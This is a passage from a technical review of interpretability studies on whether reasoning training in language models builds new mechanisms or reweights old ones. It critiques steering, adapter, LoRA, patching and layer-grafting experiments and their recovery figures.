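The hybrids for distilled models intervened about twice as often on average and still recovered much less. Model size or the choice of base model could explain part of this contrast, so the most useful comparison is at 32B, where all three reasoning models have the same base. Even there, the hybrid for the distilled model steered almost twice as many tokens as the one for the purely RL-trained model. At 1.5B the base models differ, because the distilled model started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. The other four pairs have no counterpart of the same size.

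Even when the models are matched by size, all four RL-trained ones come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four distilled ones come from DeepSeek. The nine pairs therefore compare two training recipes more than they compare RL with distillation in general. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, could have broadened the comparison, but its training mixes RL and distillation.

### How the claim changed

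Venhoff and colleagues made a broader claim in the first version of the paper, which appeared in October 2025 under the same title. It covered five pairs, the four distilled models and QwQ-32B, which they then described as trained directly with RL. In their main result, the QwQ hybrid recovered 91% of the gap on MATH500 while steering 12% of tokens. They suggested that distillation, too, may mostly teach a model when to use existing reasoning strategies, but they conclude the opposite in the final version.

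An intermediate abstract by Venhoff and colleagues lists five RL-trained and four distilled models, so it apparently still grouped QwQ-32B with the RL-trained ones. The final version puts QwQ-32B in its own category, which is more accurate but means that the strongest result in the first version no longer counts as evidence about pure RL.

The four distilled models are the same in both versions, but their recovery fell sharply. On MATH500, the first version recovered 17.7%, 3.5%, 58.2% and 57.1% of their gaps, from the smallest model to the largest, for an average of 34%. The final average of 11% is pooled differently, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The method also changed between October and the conference. The first hybrid tried several strengths for each vector and kept the token with the highest probability under the reasoning model. It also used a general vector, trained on whole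 reasoning traces and meant to capture stylistic features such as first-person writing. Base models received a chain-of-thought prompt, which the final version replaced with a bare question-and-answer format.

The recovered fraction thus depends on both the pair of models and the method of rebuilding. Someone who took a fraction above 50% to mean that the reasoning model uses mechanisms the base model already had would have concluded in 2025 that distillation added little new to the 14B and 32B models.

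### Does low recovery mean new mechanisms?

We can infer new mechanisms from the 11% figure only if a few vectors could have rebuilt the distilled models if those models used only old mechanisms. There are several reasons to doubt that they could have.

The same vector has to be used at every position in its category. Suppose half the positions labelled "checking" need more of $e_1$ and the other half need more of $e_2$, both of which the base model already writes. The best compromise is $(e_1+e_2)/2$. If later layers respond only to a strength above 0.8, this vector has no effect at any of these positions. The strength network can double it, but then every position gets the wrong feature at full strength along with the right one. Recovery could be close to zero even though training created no feature, detector or connection.

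Steering sometimes relied mostly on a few of the available vectors. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH500, "Problem Restatement" accounted for 82% of steered positions and "Metacognitive Markers" for 17%. Two vectors therefore accounted for 99% of the steering that turned a base model into one that writes thousands of tokens of varied reasoning.

The limit of 2,048 tokens may also have disadvantaged distilled models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generates about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH500. If the other distilled models generate answers of similar length, much of their training text came from the first half of a trace, before most of the checking and backtracking.

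The vectors also reached a much lower training loss for the purely RL-trained models than for the others, which Venhoff and colleagues present as independent support. But the two findings should be expected to agree, because the loss measures how well the vectors make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens, and the hybrid depends on that prediction. A lower loss after RL is also likely for a reason unrelated to mechanisms. Meng and colleagues found that where RL-trained models diverge from their base, their top token is usually among the base model's top three, so a small push can move a second choice to first. A distilled model imitates another model's wording, which may be very unlikely under the base model and therefore harder to produce with a constant vector.

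Low recovery for distilled models shows that distillation did more than switch on a handful of broad behaviours, a question the first version had left open. It is still unknown whether the other changes are new mechanisms or many fine adjustments to old ones.

### Does high recovery mean old mechanisms?

In the toy model, a hybrid with a suitable vector can pass whether or not training built anything new.

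| Change made by training | What the hybrid has to do | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A. Gain | Add more of $e_1$ | Full |
| B. Timing | Add $e_1$ after long calculations, which the reasoning model detects | Full |
| C. Rewiring | Promote "Wait" directly, without going through $e_1$ | Full |
| D. Composition | Add $e_1+e_2$ when the reasoning model detects both | Full |
| E. New direction | Add $e_3$ | Full if some later base layer responds to $e_3$, otherwise none |

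As in the token-borrowing experiments, the reasoning model always supplies the detector, so success doesn't show whether the base model could pick the right moment itself.

Venhoff and colleagues argued in 2025 that 15 vectors contain too little information to determine the correct answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors alone, but the reasoning model also sends a signal at every position. In a 1,000-token response with 12% of positions steered, the choice of positions can carry up to 530 bits, and the choice among 15 categories at each of the 120 steered positions can carry up to 470 more. The final answer to a competition problem is often a number below 1,000, which takes only 10 bits. There is no evidence that the hybrid gets answers from this signal, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule it out.

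The vectors are not necessarily features the base model already had either, because training can produce any direction in activation space that makes the base model more likely to output the reasoning model's tokens. A useful check would be to measure how much the base model's own activations vary along $V_c$, compared with the size of the shift that the hybrid applies.

Controls from the first version, all using QwQ-32B on MATH500, help separate the contributions. The recovered fractions are calculated from the reported accuracies.

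| Hybrid | Accuracy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and trained vectors, with random categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The trained vectors add about 7 points more than random ones, and only when the SAE chooses the category. With 500 problems, this difference is probably too large to be chance, while the differences among the three controls could easily be chance. So the vectors' directions and the choice of category both matter. However, nearly two-thirds of the hybrid's gain came from the general vector alone, which has nothing to do with choosing the right mechanism at the right moment. This suggests that a large part of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B was a difference in overall style or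 mode.

The categories that the RL hybrids use most support the same conclusion. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, the top two on MATH500 were "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations", which together accounted for 64% of steered positions. A base model can clearly do both. Venhoff and colleagues define a reasoning mechanism as a cognitive-like step such as verifying a result, so a mechanism in their sense is a kind of behaviour. Showing that the base model can perform such a step does not establish whether the computation that triggers it in the reasoning model already existed in the base model.

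The most direct improvement would be to train the trigger on the base model's activations alone, without using the reasoning model, then freeze it and measure recovery again. If recovery stayed at 76%, the information about when to act would already be in the base model, and the case for reweighting would be much stronger. The base model probably has some of this information, since its confidence predicts quite well where RL will change its output.

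### Learned features beside frozen MLPs

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, allow far more. They compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and let a dictionary learn whatever new features it needs. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. They train one at each layer to predict only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

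$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\text{reasoning}}_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})$$

$$\hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell)$$

$$T_\ell(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\max(0,\,W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The base MLP stays frozen, and $T_\ell$ is the adapter. The adapters have 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. The attention heads and embeddings come from the reasoning model, so the adapters rebuild only the MLP changes.

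Training minimises the KL divergence between the reasoning model's output and the rebuilt model's, the squared error between their hidden states at every layer, a "bridging" loss, and an L1 penalty that keeps the features sparse. The bridging loss measures the KL divergence that results when one model's hidden state at some layer is passed through the remaining layers of the other. It keeps the two models' intermediate layers interchangeable. Without it, the hidden states still matched closely, but mixing layers from the two models changed the output considerably more. The training text was 50,000 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B.

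The test used 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model. Top-1 error is 100% minus the top-1 agreement with the reasoning model.

| Model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same with fine-tuned MLPs instead of an adapter | 8.5% |

The last row is the practical ceiling. It doesn't reach zero, which Hu, Ward and colleagues attribute to differences between their training data and DeepSeek's. The sparsest adapter averages one active feature per layer for every ten tokens, or about three per token across the whole network.

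How much of the gap this adapter closes depends on the floor:

$$\frac{39.2-13.6}{39.2-8.5} = 83\%, \qquad \frac{28.5-13.6}{28.5-8.5} \approx 75\%$$

The first calculation includes improvements from the reasoning model's attention heads and embeddings, which close 35% of the gap without the adapter, so the second is the right measure of the adapter's contribution. The choice hardly matters for the densest adapter, which scores 98% by the first calculation and 97% by the second because it closes nearly the whole gap.

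Without an adapter, the reasoning model with base MLPs writes short answers of about 1,200 tokens, shows little sign of reasoning, and scores 56.0% on MATH500 and 5.0% on AIME 2025. Almost a third of its answers degenerate into repetition. The new attention heads are therefore not sufficient to reproduce the reasoning model's performance, though some of the damage may come from combining attention heads and MLPs that never trained together. With adapters, the answers return to the reasoning model's length, about 13,000 tokens on AIME 2025, and the model typically recovers 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain.

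This success isn't evidence for new mechanisms, because the adapter can only represent differences between the two MLPs as new features. It can represent a pure gain (case A) as a feature that reads $e_1$ and writes more $e_1$, and it would rebuild the other four changes just as readily. Deciding whether a mechanism is new requires examining what those features read and write.

### What the adapter features do

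Hu, Ward and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 features from an adapter of medium sparsity, based on the text that activates each feature and the tokens it promotes. About 48% looked like general language features, such as punctuation, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% related to behaviour distinctive to reasoning models. They infer that more of the effect of reasoning training may come from domain knowledge than from anything specific to reasoning.

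A count of features is weak evidence for this, as they partly acknowledge by calling it a rough proxy. It counts a feature that slightly changes how the model handles commas the same as one that makes the model start again. The adapters were also trained on text that was 71% mathematics, so many of their features were bound to fire on mathematical symbols, regardless of their function.

They also warn that the text that activates a feature shows which inputs trigger a new computation, but not whether the underlying representation is new. A feature that fires on doubtful steps might read a direction for doubt that the base model already had. As a partial check, they ran each feature's encoder on hidden states from the original base and reasoning models instead of the rebuilt model. The features fired on the expected tokens much more consistently with the reasoning model's hidden states than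 with the base model's, so the signals they read are not all present in the base model in the same form at the same positions. But features in later layers read the output of earlier layers, which had also changed, so a mismatch in a later layer could come from a small change in an earlier one.

In one example, the rebuilt model correctly reached 70 on an AIME problem after about 1,100 tokens, but its most likely next token was "Wait". Hu, Ward and colleagues traced this prediction mainly to features that promote hesitation words. Those features received some of their input from features that fire only on fixed formatting tokens in the prompt, and the rest directly from the text through the base model's MLPs. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer, and no adapter features that checked it or represented uncertainty.

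They then selected all 4,812 features that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire on the prompt's formatting tokens. Together these are 2.4% of the total.

| Change | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and formatting features removed | 0.5 |
| Base MLPs with formatting features only | 0.2 |
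| Base MLPs with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Base MLPs with both | 8.2 |

Removing features that promote "wait" was bound to make the word less frequent. The additions are more interesting because adding both groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had less effect. Removing both groups cut answers to less than half their length, while accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

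This looks most like case C, the rewiring case. The hesitation features turn signals that come largely from the base model into "Wait". This would fit earlier evidence for a backtracking direction in base models, though the connection from those signals to "Wait" is new. Most of the accuracy gain survives without this behaviour, so showing that "Wait" depends on old features would not explain why distilled models solve more problems.

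It may also reconcile these results with the 11% recovery for distilled models. If distillation made thousands of small new connections between mostly old signals, 15 vectors would fail to reproduce its effect, as Venhoff and colleagues found, and sparse adapters would succeed. Neither experiment supports calling those connections "genuinely new skills", as their lay summary does.

### Small changes that are enough

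The adapters have hundreds of thousands of features, but much smaller changes can also produce long reasoning. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used the smallest version of a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two trained vectors, so that for an input $x$ the output becomes

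$$Wx + b\,(a\cdot x)$$

Each such component reads one direction, $a$, and writes one direction, $b$. They added one to every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for a total of 448 components that together have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They trained these components by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and compared the result with full fine-tuning on the same traces.

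| Benchmark | Starting model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The 73% figure for AIME is imprecise because it represents only 8 of 11 additional problems. The model stayed above its starting point after all the attention components were removed, but removing all the MLP components did severe damage, which agrees with the importance of MLPs in the adapter study. Ward, Riechers and Shai caution that training on 1,000 traces probably doesn't teach a model everything a larger dataset would. The starting model had also already learned to follow instructions.

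Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, restricted the change further. They froze the base model and used RL to train only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its residual stream at every token. Their results for training and testing on MATH are below, with the recovered fractions calculated from them.

| Model | Base | One vector per layer | Full RL | Recovered |
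|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

The floors are about 1% because an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a designated box, so a base model that solved the problem but ignored the format scored zero. On the GSM8K benchmark of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% in this study and 37.8% in the first version of the Venhoff paper. Using 37.8% as a rough substitute for the floor lowers recovery on GSM8K from 92% to 84%, so some of the apparent gain in reasoning evidently came from better formatting.

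Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained 13 parameters (26 bytes) with RL, and a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K. The Qwen2.5-14B base model already scored 90.8% on that benchmark in the first Venhoff study, so the final score alone doesn't show how much the 13 parameters contributed. On harder benchmarks, including AIME, Morris and colleagues recovered 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL's performance.

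When a small change to the base model is enough to rebuild the reasoning model, the case for reweighting is strongest if the change doesn't depend on the text. A vector that is the same at every token can't detect a contradiction or determine when to backtrack, so the frozen weights must do both. A 26-byte change can hardly encode a new procedure for solving equations, and can only select among behaviours that the rest of the network makes available.

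Even here the inference has an assumption built in. Sinii and colleagues state it openly. Their results support reweighting if one accepts that a vector can only amplify features the network already has. But a constant vector can also move a threshold. Suppose a base neuron computes

$$\max(0,\; a_1+a_2-2.5)$$

where both strengths are 0 or 1. It never fires. A constant push that adds 1 to its input changes the 2.5 to 1.5, and the neuron now fires exactly when both features are active. The model has gained a working detector for a conjunction. Its input and output connections existed before training, so this still counts as reweighting in the sense used for case A, but describing it as "amplifying a feature" leaves out what changed.

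The inference fails outright for LoRA. One component with $a = e_1$ and $b$ equal to the direction that promotes "Wait" is the new connection of case C. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it would have 3,072 parameters, about two millionths of the model. A rank-1 LoRA with 448 components can hold hundreds of such connections, so its small size is little evidence about whether any of them are new. LoRA's dependence on the input also seems to matter in practice. When Sinii and colleagues trained and tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, constant vectors reached 79.9%, a rank-4 LoRA reached 85.4% and full RL reached 86.5%.

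*Resa* has a similar limitation. It describes a family of 1.5B models, each made by training an SAE on a source model and then using the SAE to guide the fine-tuning of a target model on questions and verified answers, without reasoning traces. When the target was a base model, the fine-tuned model kept over 97% of its RL-trained counterpart's performance. This shows that eliciting the ability takes little compute, but fine-tuning can also add connections.

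The sufficiency of the 13-parameter update also doesn't show how full RL works. Full RL might reach the same accuracy by building a detector that the 13-parameter version doesn't need. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that both updates change the same computations, for example by removing the small update's direction from the fully trained model and checking whether that model loses its advantage over the base model.

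## Moving directions and components between the two models

Rebuilding experiments add parts only to the base model, but transplants can go in both directions. A researcher takes a part from either model, puts it into either model and measures the result. Comparing the four combinations can show whether training created a new part or taught the rest of the network to use an old one.

### The two-by-two design

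For example, the transferred part might be a steering vector for backtracking, computed from one model's activations. The transfer counts as working if adding the vector makes the receiving model backtrack more often.

| Base vector, base host | Reasoning vector, base host | Base vector, reasoning host | Reasoning vector, reasoning host | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Works | Old direction, old use; training changed when or how strongly the model writes it |
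| Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Old direction, new use |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Works | New direction that the base model's later layers can already use |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | New direction, new use |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The vector doesn't control the behaviour |

Rewiring (case C) produces the pattern in which both vectors work, but only in the reasoning host.

The inference also depends on what is moved. A steering vector doesn't include a mechanism for detecting when to apply it, because the researcher decides when to add it. An activation contains the result of everything the donor model computed up to that point. Weights contain the computation itself, but after the move they act on the host model's inputs.

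When the part is a set of activations or weights, putting it back into its own model changes nothing, so two of the four combinations are the unmodified models. The base model's score is the floor and the reasoning model's score is the ceiling. Putting the reasoning model's part into the base model tests whether the part is sufficient for the gain, and putting the base model's part into the reasoning model tests whether the trained version is necessary for it.

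### A backtracking direction that only the reasoning model uses

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the best-known example of a base-model direction that works only in the reasoning model. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer 300 prompts and used another language model to label the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran both R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on these traces. For each model, they computed a direction by taking the average activation shortly before backtracking and subtracting the average activation across the traces.

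The vectors steered best when they came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Of the 32 layers, those around layer 10 gave the most effective vectors, so the main experiments use layer 10. They measure backtracking as the share of output words that are "wait" or "hmm".

Adding the base-derived vector to the reasoning model raised this share about as much as adding the reasoning-derived vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is far higher than chance would produce, but either vector's direction accounts for only about 55% of the other's squared length (0.74²).

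A vector could raise the count of "wait" by directly promoting that word. To check for this, Ward and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. The base-derived vector from layer 10 did not noticeably promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers promoted these words but steered less well. The layer-10 vector also outperformed five baselines: the mean activation, random noise, a scaled copy of the current activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. Random noise also had some effect, and the outputs remained coherent.

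The direction was already in the base model, and probably some version of its detector was too. The base model's activations differ before backtracking only if it computes something different at those positions, though that could be a superficial property of the preceding sentence. The response of later layers seems to be new. The hybrid with base MLPs supports this reading, since its hesitation features took much of their input from the base model's own signals.

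The failure in the base host is weaker evidence for a new response than it looks, because the base model rarely writes "Wait". For example, suppose the probability that the next sentence begins with "Wait" is 2% in the reasoning model and 0.01% in the base model. If the vector raises the logit of "Wait" by 2 in both, these probabilities rise to 13% and 0.07%, and a word count would miss the increase in the base model. The control is to run both hosts on the same reasoning trace and compare the change in the log-odds of "Wait" at the same positions. Equal changes would mean that the base model already responds to the direction but starts from a lower probability of writing "Wait".

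The vector's success in the reasoning model is ambiguous for a different reason. It worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that the model combines several signals before it backtracks. But strong steering might also trigger "Wait" through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use, and the effect of random noise makes this more plausible. One control is to limit the strength to values the direction reaches in unsteered traces. Another is to remove the direction from the reasoning model and see whether it backtracks less often.

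Ward and colleagues expect the direction to explain only part of the behaviour. It is active across much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it and often doesn't backtrack when it is active. The word count is also a rough measure of backtracking. Their language-model judge classified 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking in unsteered text, but only 48% at the two highest steering strengths. They studied a single distilled model and present the result as an existence proof.

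### Patching activations between models

Cross-model activation patching copies one model's activations into another while both read the same input, whereas steering adds the same vector everywhere. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a study of entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with phrases such as "the apple is in Box F", and then asks what one box contains. Llama-7B answered 66% of these prompts correctly, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, answered 82% correctly.

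In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group reads the structure of the text, the second detects the position of the right object, and the third passes that position on. The fourth group, the Value Fetcher heads, looks up the object at that position and writes it as the answer. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, these 72 heads still reached 66% accuracy. The same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models reached 73% and 72%.

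Prakash and colleagues then copied the output of each group of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. The Value Fetcher outputs raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy, and the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably. They concluded that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism, because the base circuit was still present after fine-tuning, its groups kept their functions, and the base model could use the fine-tuned activations.

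That is a fair description of the algorithm, but the base circuit accounts for less of the improvement than its scores suggest. The 72 heads retained 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy. With the unmodified base model as the floor, the recovered fraction is only

$$\frac{73-66}{82-66} \approx 44\%$$

and for FLoat-7B it is about 38%. More than half of the gain therefore depended on heads outside the base circuit. The circuits that the researchers found in the fine-tuned models had 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, but about a hundred heads now played a part in a computation to which they had previously contributed little.

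The patching result also doesn't show which heads training changed. Suppose training improved only the heads that detect the position and didn't change the weights of the Value Fetcher heads. The Value Fetcher heads would produce better outputs in the fine-tuned model because they receive better inputs, and copying those outputs into the base model would still transfer the whole gain.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls for this problem by copying a component's weights instead of its activations, so the component runs in the base model on the base model's own inputs. In the example, patching the Value Fetcher weights would achieve nothing, while patching the weights of the position-detecting heads would improve the answer. When Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, they identified early components as the likely source of the trained behaviour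 and found that many middle-layer heads mainly collected and routed signals from them. They measured how far a patch restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction, which is not quite the same as restoring the behaviour.

Weight patching can also miss changes. If training altered two components that depend on each other, moving either one alone may have no effect. Using both weight and activation patching is more informative. If a component's activations transfer the gain but its weights don't, the component probably either passes on a change made elsewhere or needs input from another trained component.

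### Attention heads that join the circuit

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) reached a conclusion about reasoning models that seems to contradict the one about entity tracking. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to a model's output, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, and simplified the resulting circuit with a cut-off of 0.1. They call a head emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

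Distilled models kept about two-thirds of the baseline's heads and added many others. When the researchers ran SFT themselves on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, new heads accumulated steadily. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained to the end. Under GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and the few that remained overlapped little with those from SFT. Park and colleagues infer that SFT and distillation build new pathways, while GRPO mostly reorganises existing ones. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where GRPO activated many more heads after step 500.

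To test whether emergent heads matter, researchers zeroed the outputs of about 5 to 10 heads at a time in two distilled models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the baseline's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
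| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

These results don't show that the emergent heads are especially important. In the 1.5B model, removing them lowered the AIME 2024 score by one problem out of 30, and it lowered the AMC score less than removing heads from the baseline's circuit did. In the 7B model, removing them raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems. The strongest evidence for their importance comes from AIME 2025, where the 1.5B model fell from 26.6% to 16.6% without them and to 23.3% without the baseline's heads.

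After the researchers' own SFT run, zeroing about 10 emergent heads lowered scores sharply on every benchmark, often to nearly zero. This result is hard to interpret because, as the trivia heads show, removing a few important heads can wreck a small model for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Zeroing also removes a head's constant contribution, which later layers may rely on. Park and colleagues tried replacing each head's output with its average instead. In a pilot test on AMC, this lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 50% for both emergent and baseline heads.

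They also scaled heads up and down in the baseline model, which directly tests the effect of changing only the heads' strength. For a set of heads that emerged early in GRPO training, amplifying their outputs by 30% raised accuracy on MATH from 56% to 60%. Halving their outputs raised MATH accuracy to 63% but lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 13.3% to 3.3%. If training had improved MATH accuracy simply by amplifying these heads, halving their outputs should have reduced it.

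The definition of "emergent" is also a problem, because a head can enter the circuit by crossing a threshold. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1 and a head's strongest connection scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 afterwards. The head counts as emergent, although its importance rose by less than a quarter. A head whose strongest connection rose from 0.11 to 0.90 would not count, because it was already in the circuit. With a fixed quota of 5,000 connections, a connection can also enter the circuit because others became weaker.

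The control is a continuous measure of importance. Park and colleagues calculate one for each head,

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $I$ is the head's share of the circuit's total importance and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They report that it qualitatively supports their classification. It still uses only connections above the cut-off, however, and it exaggerates changes in unimportant heads. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, a head that goes from 0.01% to 0.1% of the total scores 0.82, close to the maximum of 1. It would be better to report both importance values without a cut-off, and to call a head new only if its importance before training was no greater than that of randomly chosen heads.

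The results also depend on the choice of texts and baselines. Park and colleagues found each circuit by contrasting two openings to an answer, one typical of the baseline and one typical of the reasoning model, and swapped the roles of these openings between the two models. Some differences in heads may therefore come from the text rather than the models. For the distilled models, the baseline was also the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math, whereas DeepSeek started from the plain pretrained model. A head present in the pretrained model but lost during instruction tuning would wrongly appear to be a product of distillation.

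### Swapping modules in text models

Researchers can swap weights between models without deciding which heads belong to a circuit. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, replaced one type of module throughout Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the version from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They were most interested in the attention output projection, the matrix that writes the attention heads' results into the residual stream, because distillation had changed it more than most other modules.

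| Module from the distilled model | AIME 2024 | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.7% | 2,421 |
| Output projection | 20.0% | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value projections | 0.0% | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0.0% | 15,532 |
| All (distilled model) | 23.3% | 11,892 |

Swapping the output projection recovered 80% of the gap, or four additional problems out of 30, and Shao and Wu hypothesise that this module is the most important for reasoning. At 7B, the swap made answers longer but brought no notable gain. Shao and Wu attribute the lack of gain to a mismatch between the two models' normalisation layers, but copying those layers as well did not help.

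Moving the reasoning model's MLPs into the base model produced a model that repeated phrases such as "walking speeds increase" until its output became meaningless. This doesn't show that MLPs are unimportant for reasoning, because the trained MLPs had adjusted to the trained attention modules and in the base model received inputs unlike those they were trained on. The hybrid with base MLPs had all of the reasoning model's attention heads and still showed little sign of reasoning, so the output projection is unlikely to be sufficient in general.

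To tell incompatibility from a missing mechanism, a researcher can test the merged model on ordinary text that both original models predict well. If its predictions are much worse than either original model's, the transplant damaged the model and the result is inconclusive. If its predictions are normal and only the reasoning is missing, the failure is stronger evidence of a missing mechanism. Swapping the same module in the opposite direction also helps, because mismatched parts should cause damage in both directions.

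### Grafting whole layers

Neighbouring layers that trained together may be easier to move as a block. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) grafted blocks covering 15% to 35% of a reasoning model's layers into the instruction-tuned model of the same architecture. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models were distilled, and the other three had gone through SFT, RL and preference training.

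The researchers chose a block by comparing each layer's activations with those of every other layer and finding the run of layers whose pattern of similarities differed most between the base and reasoning models. Grafting the chosen blocks raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on 87 MATH problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. Grafting blocks of the same size that did not overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. Blocks with the largest relative weight changes also did worse than those chosen by activation similarity in all 18 comparisons, which is a reason not to infer a module's importance from how much its weights changed.

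The researchers had used the 87 MATH problems to choose the blocks, so they also tested the grafts on 413 others. Accuracy rose in five of the six hosts, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. A separate test like this matters whenever researchers try many transplants, because the best result usually overstates the true effect. *Beyond Learning* (2026) reports up to 100% recovery when moving modules between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but that figure is the best case.

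Lee and colleagues also checked whether the grafts worked only by making answers longer. They forced five unmodified hosts to keep writing whenever the hosts tried to stop early, and tested two forced lengths. On the 87 problems, one of the two lengths beat the graft in two of the hosts. On both years of AIME, the graft beat both lengths in four of the five hosts, so extra length doesn't explain most of the benefit there.

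Even so, some grafts seem to have worked differently from their donors. In the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, the graft raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.5 points but left the host less similar to the donor than grafts placed elsewhere did. Some grafts also solved problems that neither the donor nor the host had solved. A successful graft can therefore create a computation that exists in neither original model. To check for this, researchers can compare the merged model's token predictions with the donor's, as Lee and colleagues did, and test whether the two models solve the same problems.

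In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took layers 8 to 14 from successive SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and put them into the base model. On the 87 MATH problems, the gain was 0.4 points with layers from the earliest checkpoint, 14.6 points with layers from step 20,000, and only 6.9 and 8.0 points with layers from the last two checkpoints. The decline appeared in all three runs, although individual gains varied widely, from −4.6 to 24.1 points. The SFT model itself had kept improving on AIME after step 12,000. The layers probably came to depend on changes elsewhere in the network, so they helped less when moved without those changes.

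An experiment with a medical model shows why both off-diagonal combinations need to be tested. Lee and colleagues moved layers 13 to 18 from a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into the original. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, which is 66% of the gap between the two models. Putting the original's layers into the medical model did not reduce its accuracy, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%. The trained layers were enough to transfer much of the gain, but the medical model didn't need them, presumably because other layers had learned something that could take their place.

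### Why separate transplants don't add up

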